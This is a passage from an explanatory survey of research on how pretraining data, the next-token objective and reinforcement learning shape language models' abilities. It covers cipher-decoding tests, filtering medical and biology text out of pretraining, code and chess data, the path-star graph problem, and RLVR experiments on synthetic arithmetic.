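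One of the test sentences ended "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In rot-13 the two words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose a model rates "chanted" as a 20 times better fit to the coded text, but "changed" is 100 times more probable in that sentence. Then "changed" is 5 times more probable overall. If the model were better at rot-13 and rated "chanted" as a 1,000 times better fit, "chanted" would be 10 times more probable overall.

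This gives three predictions:

- **Output probability.** Models should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text.
- **Task frequency.** Models should be more accurate on tasks that are common in the training text, because practice makes their estimates of fit more precise.
- **Input probability.** This should matter less often, because a model can usually apply a procedure to an input it has never seen. It should matter when only past experience with that particular input can supply the answer, as with a public figure's birthday.

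### The cipher test and ten others

McCoy and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) on eleven tasks. All five are long out of date.

The researchers varied how common the task was by changing the shift. Rot-12 turns "Stay here!" into "Efmk tqdq!" and is no harder to undo than rot-13. But rot-13 is over 100 times more common in web text, because people use it in online forums to hide puzzle hints. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages at the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% at every other shift.

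To vary the probability of the output, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the hidden sentence. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is a probable sentence. Swapping in less likely words gives "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling those words gives "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

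Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Output | 83% | 2% |
| Translating English into Pig Latin | Task variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

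The errors also fit the analysis. Given one message in rot-10, GPT-4 replied with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If a model can barely determine which answer fits, its output depends almost entirely on how probable the text is, and famous quotations are very probable.

In most tasks, the probability of the input had little or no effect. The exception was the birthday task, where it had a large effect in all five models, as the analysis had predicted. The evidence on inputs is more telling because it doesn't fit the looser theory that models simply do better with familiar material, under which familiar inputs should help about as much as familiar outputs.

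Some results did not fit the general pattern. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, though it still did best with a shift of 13, and its accuracy at forming acronyms did not depend significantly on output probability. Gemini 1.0 decoded no cipher messages, so the cipher test could not show whether it followed the pattern.

### What reasoning training changed in o1

OpenAI trained its o1 model with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. In October 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the study on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

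The performance gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed. Earlier models were much better at making an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. It also did about equally well on rot-13 and rot-12, and on sorting in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order.

Output probability still affected o1, whose accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare versions of a task also came back on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden sentences were improbable, it was better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12.

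Bayes' rule predicts that last result. When the hidden sentence is probable, a model can find it with only a rough estimate of how well it fits the ciphertext. When the sentence is improbable, the estimate has to be precise enough to outweigh the higher probability of other text, and a model has had less training in making precise estimates for rot-12.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed how many tokens it used. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the right answer, o1 typically used more tokens when that probability was low. It also used far more on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. The rare versions therefore seem to have still been harder for o1, with the extra reasoning making up for the difficulty. On the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, token use barely differed.

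McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning training and the remaining gaps to next-word prediction. That is plausible, but an explanation that combines the two would fit almost any mixture of gains and gaps. OpenAI had also not published how it trained o1.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

The difference between common and rare shifts has nearly disappeared for ordinary words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on seven-letter words in all 25 shifts, with 25 words per shift. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, got 93.6% right at its lowest reasoning effort and 98.4% at its highest. At the highest effort it made only ten errors in 625, too few for a pattern like GPT-4's. GPT-4o, which was not given this kind of reasoning training, got 79.5%. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the experiment could not detect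 an effect of output probability.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, did vary the output, but again only GPT-4o had much success. It decoded real English at rates of 100%, 80% and 68% for shifts of 3, 6 and 9, but nonsense words at only 28%, 40% and 32%. The common shift of 3 gave no advantage on nonsense, the opposite of o1's result, but each figure is based on only 25 texts.

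Frequency does not predict every cipher result. In Li, Pei and colleagues' *CipherBank* (2025), models saw three coded examples and had to infer the rule. A later version of o1 decoded 79% of texts in both Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, and the Polybius cipher, which replaces letters with grid positions, but 60% in rot-13, which is probably the most familiar of the three. DeepSeek-R1 followed the expected order, with 73% on rot-13, 59% on Atbash and 44% on Polybius.

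Models make errors much like "changed" for "chanted", on a larger scale, when well-known puzzles are altered. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the stock solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found the same kind of failure in reasoning models, even when the change made the puzzle trivial. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two small models trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when a problem's rules contradicted familiar facts.

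The largest recent gap is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in ordinary and in deliberately strange programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the strange languages. GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge-98, where the program runs around a two-dimensional grid. Python has 340 to 60,000 times as many public repositories as the strange languages.

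The languages are hard by design as well as rare, so rarity cannot fully explain the low scores. Brainfuck has 2,028 repositories, compared with 86 for Befunge-98, yet the best score in Brainfuck was only 6.2%. Whitespace has 125, and no model solved any problem in it. The cipher comparison isolates the effect of rarity better because rot-12 and rot-13 are equally difficult.

None of these studies tests a reasoning model newer than o1 on both probable and improbable cipher messages. They show that, for simple procedures, a task's frequency matters much less than it used to, and that familiar answers still misled reasoning models in 2025. How strongly output probability affects the models of late 2026 is an open question.

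### Could tokenisation explain the results?

The trouble might come from the input format rather than the objective, as with the r's in "strawberry". Tokenisation does matter, since *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) got meaningful letter counts only after changing how the text was split into tokens. Models in that study also counted rare letters 3 to 14 percentage points better than common ones, which a simple preference for common material would not predict.

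But models can count letters accurately despite tokenisation. McCoy and colleagues found in a spelling test that the models they studied could spell their tokens. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it, and two Claude models made no errors either way.

Models are still more accurate on probable outputs than on improbable ones when tokenisation is held nearly constant. The shuffled sentences in the original study contain the same words as the unshuffled ones. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) used only seven-letter words that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into exactly two tokens. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the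 word was. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

Difficulty also affected accuracy in the same experiment. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again from 20 to 25, where it is quicker to go forwards through the alphabet than back. Accuracy also jumped at 13, even though that shift takes the most steps when the shorter direction is used. GPT-4 therefore seems to have carried out the procedure, with some chance of error at each step, while also drawing on what was common in its training text.

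### Could the data explain them without the objective?

This rival explanation is much harder to dismiss. Variants of Pig Latin differ only in the ending they add to words that start with a vowel. One large text collection contains 68 mentions of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay", 8 of "-hay" and none of "-say". When models translated into these variants, their accuracy broadly followed the counts. Because the tasks are almost identical, this is good evidence that frequency matters, but any system that learns from examples might show the same pattern.

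McCoy and colleagues themselves expect any system that uses statistical learning to be sensitive to task frequency, and any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. The output results are therefore evidence of the effects of teaching a model which texts are probable. Next-word prediction is only one way to do that, so the results support a narrower claim than the title of their paper suggests.

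Frequency in web text also does not reliably predict a model's biases. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but each model favoured some shifts over others. Two Gemma 3 models favoured low shifts, although 13 is by far the most common on the web, and Llama 3.2 gave more weight to high ones.

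Tests on finished models can show that errors occur where an analysis predicted them, and matched test items can rule out some other causes, but these tests cannot show which part of training caused the errors. Developers keep their training text secret, so researchers estimate frequencies in it from public collections of text and probabilities from an older model, GPT-2. The tested models had also gone through later training stages, which McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis. They chose tasks on which they expected errors and tested no people, so their results provide little evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use or how uneven models' abilities are compared with people's.

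Changing the training objective can change a model's behaviour even when the data stay the same. Masked diffusion, for example, hides random tokens and trains the model to fill them in. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) and *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both compare it with next-token prediction while keeping the data and architecture the same. In the second paper, 93.4% of the masked model's texts had a unique opening, compared with 3.3% of the next-token model's.

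The two models would need similar overall accuracy on the cipher test, because a model that scores near 0% or 100% cannot show a large gap between probable and improbable sentences. If the masked model had a much smaller gap, that would be evidence that next-token prediction contributes to the errors. Equal gaps would rule out left-to-right prediction in particular as the cause, but not text modelling in general, because masked diffusion also teaches a model which texts are probable. Testing the effect of text modelling would require a training objective under which a sentence's probability doesn't help, such as picking the correct decoding from several equally plausible sentences. The models would also have to be fairly large, because McCoy and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo and Llama 2 both scored 0% on most of the tasks.

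## Experiments that change the pretraining data or the prediction task

Researchers who train their own models can change one part of pretraining and keep everything else the same, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model. Some have kept next-token prediction but removed or added text on one subject. Others have kept the same problems and answers but changed what the model predicts, or which input it can use to make the prediction.

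### Removing medicine from the training text

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train language models that know almost no medicine but are otherwise normal. Their wider aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, but they used medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They defined medicine as what a clinician might use, such as symptoms, treatments, drugs and virology, and excluded psychiatry, public health and general biology.

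The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A small classifier labelled every token as medical or not, using the words on both sides because "virus" is medical in an article about infections but not in one about computer security. Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its predictions of them don't count towards its score. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it either. For comparison, they also tried document filtering, which drops every page that a separate classifier rates as medical.

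Document filtering is less precise because medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of pages had no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, and about half of the tokens on those pages were not medical. Filtering by document therefore leaves in many medical passages and removes a lot of non-medical text.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each method, along with unfiltered models of the same sizes. Their main measure is a compute slowdown, which they calculate in three steps:

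1. They measure the loss of each unfiltered model on medical research articles and plot it against the computing power used in training. The points give a curve, roughly L ∝ C^(−α), on which the loss falls slowly as compute grows.
2. They measure the loss of a filtered model, trained with compute C_f, on the same articles.
3. They find the point on the unfiltered curve that has the same loss and read off its compute, C_b.

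The slowdown is C_f / C_b. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, it was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The model trained with token removal was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly with compute. If α were 0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% above the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% above it. The 7,000 figure also depends on the shape of the curve at very small model sizes. Compute in this kind of training grows with roughly the square of model size, so an unfiltered model with the same loss as the filtered one would have only about 22 million parameters.

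Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, then tested them on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the US licensing exam. The models trained on filtered data scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

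Another language model judged the token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models wrote about low temperatures. They could still produce fluent sentences with medical words, but the sentences reflected little of what those words mean.

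Loss masking is especially useful for separating the effects of data and objective because it changes the objective. The masked model received the same medical text as the unfiltered one, but its predictions of that text didn't count toward the loss, and it too scored near chance on the exams. A model seems to learn little about a subject from text it isn't trained to predict.

The loss-masked model did learn something from reading the text, however. Rathi and Radford measured how much further training on medical articles each model needed to match the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed about four times as much as the one trained with loss masking.

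The same test shows whether knowledge is missing or suppressed. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal handling of a chosen subject, to an unfiltered model. At first, the resulting model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones. But it needed to train on only one-thirteenth as much medical text as the token-removal model to catch up with the unfiltered model. Apparently, it still had its medical knowledge, and a little training restored its access to it.

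### Removing documents about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text closer to the real concern and used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of specialist terms from papers relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens.

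The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on this version, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

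The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge during 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Safeguards added to a finished model were far weaker. One, circuit breaking, quickly failed when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

However, the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so they could still use facts they lacked when the text supplied them. Filtering had therefore changed the models' knowledge much more than their reasoning.

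Adding false information did not work as a substitute for removal. O'Brien and colleagues mixed in documents with deliberately wrong biology, expecting scores to fall further, but the documents often raised them. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Adding code

Experiments that add text are harder to interpret, because the new text displaces other text if the total amount is fixed and gives the model more training overall if it isn't. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) deals with this by testing both mixtures that keep the total fixed and mixtures that increase it.

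*DeepSeekMath* (2024) measured how training on code affects a model's mathematical ability. It continued pretraining copies of the same model on 400 billion tokens of code, 150 billion tokens of mathematics, or both. It then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. In some tests the model had to reason in words, and in others it could write a Python program to get the answer.

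| Further pretraining | GSM8K, in words | MATH, in words | GSM8K, with Python | MATH, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Code | 5.9% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics | 20.5% | 13.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

Training on code mostly improved the skill that code directly demonstrates, writing programs. Training on code before mathematics raised the scores for solving problems in words by only 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points, and this model had also trained on 400 billion more tokens than the one trained only on mathematics. The last two rows show that order also mattered. Both models trained on the same amounts of code and mathematics with the same objective, but mixing the two instead of training on code first made the model worse at solving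 problems in words and better at solving them with Python.

An earlier comparison found a larger effect. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model with code in its pretraining text beat a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text across six reasoning tasks. Only two of the tasks involved programming. It is still unclear why code helps. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists code's regular syntax, layered structure and style as possible reasons.

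### Chess in GPT-4's training data

Chess is a popular example of a skill that came from added data. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy said that the models' chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data. He was repeating something he had seen on the internet, not speaking from inside knowledge.

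*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves. OpenAI selected the games for quality, including only those between players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. The appendix doesn't give the number of games, compare GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5's, or attribute any improvement to the games.

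The order of events is also more complicated than in Karpathy's account. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as the first model good at chess that was not designed for games. OpenAI released it in September 2023, after GPT-4. According to Rauno, a contributor to an online forum, it played at about 1800 Elo and beat GPT-4, often because GPT-4 proposed illegal moves. If both had seen many games, something besides the data must explain why the model from the older line played better. Chat training may be one reason, since it could make a model worse at continuing a bare list of moves.

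The best evidence for the data explanation is a comparison between companies. Willison (2024) wrote in November that no model from outside OpenAI had shown any talent for chess, and attributed this to the chess games in OpenAI's training data. But the companies' models also differed in many other ways. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the games.

Karpathy concluded in the talk that users depend on whatever data the laboratories happen to include, and that models are strongest on subjects that the laboratories care about and where answers can be checked. This gives data a larger role than it had five months earlier in *The space of minds*, where Karpathy held that the objective matters most.

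### The path-star problem

To study the objective, researchers need a task on which they can change the prediction and leave the underlying problems alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed one. A path-star graph has a central point with several arms of equal length, and each point has a random number as its name. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the central point and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example:

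- Links: 8→1, 4→6, 3→7, 4→8, 1→9, 6→3
- Start: 4
- Goal: 7

The answer is 4, 6, 3, 7. An easy way to find it is to work backwards. The link that ends in 7 starts at 3, the link that ends in 3 starts at 6, and the link that ends in 6 starts at 4, the centre. Going forwards, the only decision is the first step, from 4 to either 6 or 8, because after that each point has just one link leading outwards.

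In ordinary next-token training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. If the correct path begins 4, 6, 3, the model is given 4, 6 when it has to predict the 3. It only has to find the link that starts at 6, which it can do without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

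The cheat works for every token except the first step, so only that token could train the model to work backwards. Learning this from a single token is hard. Suppose the backward search takes four operations and the model could use any of ten at each point. Only one of the 10,000 combinations is right, and a combination with three correct operations predicts the first step no better than a guess, so training can't build on partial success. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions, that the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the path.

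A model that cheats and guesses still has high average accuracy during training. On the graph above, it would correctly predict 83% of the training tokens after the start, but it would choose the right arm only half the time when it had to write the path itself.

The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they found the path about as often as random guessing would (50% with two arms, 20% with five). This happened with a transformer, the standard design for language models, and with Mamba, a different design. It also happened with GPT-2 large, which had already been pretrained on ordinary text. When the researchers gave a model a random first step, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was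 there.

Two changes to the training task helped. One was to have the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. Each token then follows from a single link, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. This shows that the models could represent and learn the solution, and that the forward order had kept them from finding it.

In the other, called teacherless training, placeholders hid the earlier answer tokens, so the model could not use them as a shortcut and had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On some easier graphs, the models solved new examples and learned the later points on the path first, as would be expected if they were working backwards from the goal. On most graphs, though, the task became so hard that the models could not learn even the training examples.

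Training a model to predict several future tokens at each position is a less drastic change. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced the failure of next-token prediction on star-shaped graphs and found that multi-token prediction succeeded. The benefit was smaller in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in the right order. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) compared ordinary training on that puzzle with a basic version of multi-token prediction that predicts two tokens. Predicting two tokens raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3% with the smallest training set, but only from 77.9% to 79.3% with the largest, so more data removed much of the difference between the objectives.

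In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models trained on stories became worse at predicting the next token when they were also trained to predict later ones.

### Is next-token prediction really at fault?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the path-star problem reveals a basic flaw in next-token prediction. Frydenlund first confirmed that models fail even on graphs with nine points and an endless supply of new examples. Several small changes then made the task learnable on small graphs while keeping next-token prediction:

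- hiding some of the earlier answer tokens at random during training
- setting goals partway along the arms as well as at the ends
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on graphs whose arms branch, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs

A model can still use the cheat when the goals or lengths vary, so the cheat cannot be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that the original task lacks easier versions. A goal two steps from the centre requires a short backward search, and a model that has learned that search can extend it to three steps and then four. When every goal is at the end of an equally long arm, the model has to learn the whole search at once.

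Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the models had to match the first point of every arm with its last point before writing the path. This requires following each arm but not choosing between them. The models picked out the right first and last points but usually failed to match them, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. The difficulty seems to lie in following an arm of unfamiliar links all at once.

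None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs gained more arms or longer ones. The results refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn the task at all, but they don't show that it learns this kind of search well.

### Data and objective as separate causes

The filtering experiments show that changing the training data can change what a model can do, even when the objective stays the same. Training with and without document filtering scores each token used in the same way, but only the unfiltered models learned much about the missing subject. However, the filters largely removed factual knowledge. A skill such as keeping track of a long argument is learned from text about every subject, so there may be no set of documents whose removal would eliminate it.

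On path-star graphs, the objective had its own effect. Even when the graphs and correct paths stayed the same, changing what the model predicted or what it could see sometimes took it from guessing to solving the task. Changing the graphs or goals under the original objective could do the same. The failure needed both next-token prediction and a set of examples with no easier cases, so it makes little sense to ask what share of it each caused. For the same reason, if a weakness in a commercial model disappears after its developer adds data, the objective may still have contributed to it.

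All these models are far smaller than current commercial ones. On the medical exams, Rathi and Radford could use only models of the largest size they trained, because smaller ones did too poorly even without filtering. Filtering became more effective as model size increased across the range they tested, but they warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool. The path-star models were mostly tiny and trained only on graphs, and GPT-2 large dates from 2019.

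Newer models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Frydenlund's models easily learned the path-star task when they first wrote the path in reverse. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) excludes written steps from its star-graph tests because it studies planning inside the model. A reasoning model could have the same internal weakness and still give the right answer if it had learned to write out the backward search.

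## Experiments that control every training stage

Because developers keep their pretraining text secret, outsiders often can't tell whether a commercial model learned a skill from reinforcement learning or from worked examples in that text. The same is true of many models with downloadable parameters. Researchers often study reinforcement learning with Qwen models, for example, but Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in the pretraining data.

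Some researchers train small models from scratch on text they chose or generated, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They know which problems appeared at each stage of training, so they can tell whether a skill emerged during RLVR or earlier.

### How the pretraining mixture affects what RLVR amplifies

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three question-and-answer datasets, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM's answers are short programs, OpenMathInstruct1's are programs in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2's are in ordinary language. The researchers then applied RLVR using GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and tracked which format each model used.

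Before RLVR, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets used all three formats. Within one pass over the RLVR problems, it answered almost entirely in TinyGSM's format, and its pass@1 rose most over the same period. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some ordinary-language answers and kept pass@64 steady, and the final pass@1 was about the same.

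It was hard to predict which format a model would favor after RLVR. One small model, trained on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet RLVR moved it to TinyGSM's. A model trained with eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1 began with similar shares, but RLVR moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM-format answers were more accurate at the start. It ended up less accurate than the four-pass model.

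Model size also affected which format RLVR amplified. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same three sets as the small one shifted to ordinary language, which had initially been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. It still finished with a higher score than the small model. Pretraining determined which formats were available, but neither their frequency nor their accuracy was enough to predict which one RLVR would amplify.

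Besides selecting a format, RLVR on school problems improved scores on harder competition problems. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with TinyGSM as its only question set went from 4.8% to 9.6% pass@1 on 500 competition problems. With all three sets in pretraining, the score rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. Zhao and colleagues point out that the OpenMathInstruct sets contain problems much like the competition ones, so the second improvement doesn't show that the model learned to solve a new kind of problem.

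### Arithmetic problems of known difficulty

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, designed an experiment that let them measure how far a problem lay beyond the pretraining data. A program generates each problem from a dependency graph, whose points are quantities and whose links show which quantities depend on which. They measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, which they count as the number of links. The program then writes the problem as a story, and it can use the same graph for a story about animals in zoos, schools in cities or films at festivals.

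One of their school problems, slightly reworded, goes like this:

- Westhaven has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools.
- Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds.
- Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford.
- The number of elementary schools in Evervale equals its number of public high schools plus the number of medical schools in Westhaven.
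- Evervale has 22 schools in total. How many are public high schools?

Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x public high schools, it has x + 2 elementary schools. Then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2. The problem never states that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the model has to supply that fact.

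Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of such problems and their solutions, each with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RLVR with about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. In testing, an attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

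On familiar problems, with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so RLVR could only make it more reliable.

The results were different on longer problems. The base model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. RLVR on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 in both ranges. The largest gain in these experiments was 42 percentage points. The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is especially informative because neither pretraining nor RLVR included problems that long.

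The results depended on the choice of training problems. Rewards rose substantially during training on problems with 9 to 12 or 11 to 14 operations, but levelled off on those with 7 to 10 or 17 to 20. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. Zhang and colleagues call the range of difficulty where training helps the model's edge of competence. They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves at least once in many attempts.

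Pretraining can move this edge. Another experiment kept the RLVR problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. RLVR helped most when that share was moderate. At 20%, it raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It helped less when pretraining had covered the harder problems more fully, because the base model was already better at them.

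*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used tasks that chained four string operations, such as rotating a word or shifting its letters. Supervised training on combined operations brought accuracy to about 40%, and RLVR then raised it to about 50%. RLVR alone stayed below 3%, even with twice the training budget. The supervised training had made correct attempts common enough for RLVR to reinforce them.

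### How much pretraining a new setting needs

A model may solve a problem in one setting and fail when the same problem appears in another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pretraining models on zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations and school problems of only 2 operations. They varied the share of school problems in pretraining, then trained the models with RLVR on an equal mixture of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

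RLVR failed to teach the model to solve longer school problems when school problems made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. When they made up 1%, RLVR worked even on school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had already learned long calculations from zoo problems and the vocabulary of schools from very short school problems, and RLVR taught it to combine the two.

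The 1% figure is not a general threshold. When the school problems in pretraining covered all lengths instead of only two operations, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if RLVR used only zoo problems. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, transfer also depended on the RLVR mixture. There was little transfer if school problems made up 1% or less of the RLVR problems, but at 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

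It is also unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters, because these experiments kept the size of the corpus fixed. In a 10-billion-token corpus, 1% is about 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

### Dividing computing power between mid-training and RLVR

Mid-training can also prepare a model for problems beyond its pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with RLVR using equal compute, and drew most of the problems in both stages from the 11-to-14 range. They estimated that an RLVR problem with six attempts takes as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens, mostly because the model trains on all six attempts.

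The best way to split compute between mid-training and RLVR depended on problem length and the metric. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on RLVR gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the reverse split gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20. On these longer problems, combining the stages beat RLVR alone by up to 10.8 percentage points. But with a large enough budget, RLVR alone gave the best pass@128 on them, so part of mid-training's advantage was that it saved compute.

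If one finished model improves more than another under the same RLVR programme, its developers may simply have prepared it better. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason Qwen models tend to respond better to RLVR than Llama models do.

One version of the reward depended 80% on the intermediate steps and 20% on the final answer. Rewarding the steps improved pass@1 on the longest problems by about 4 to 5%. Some of this gain is to be expected, because the test also required correct steps.

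### Learning to combine known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR can teach a model to combine operations that it has learned separately. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already trained model, so they did not control its pretraining. Instead, they taught it skills under names that it could not have seen before.

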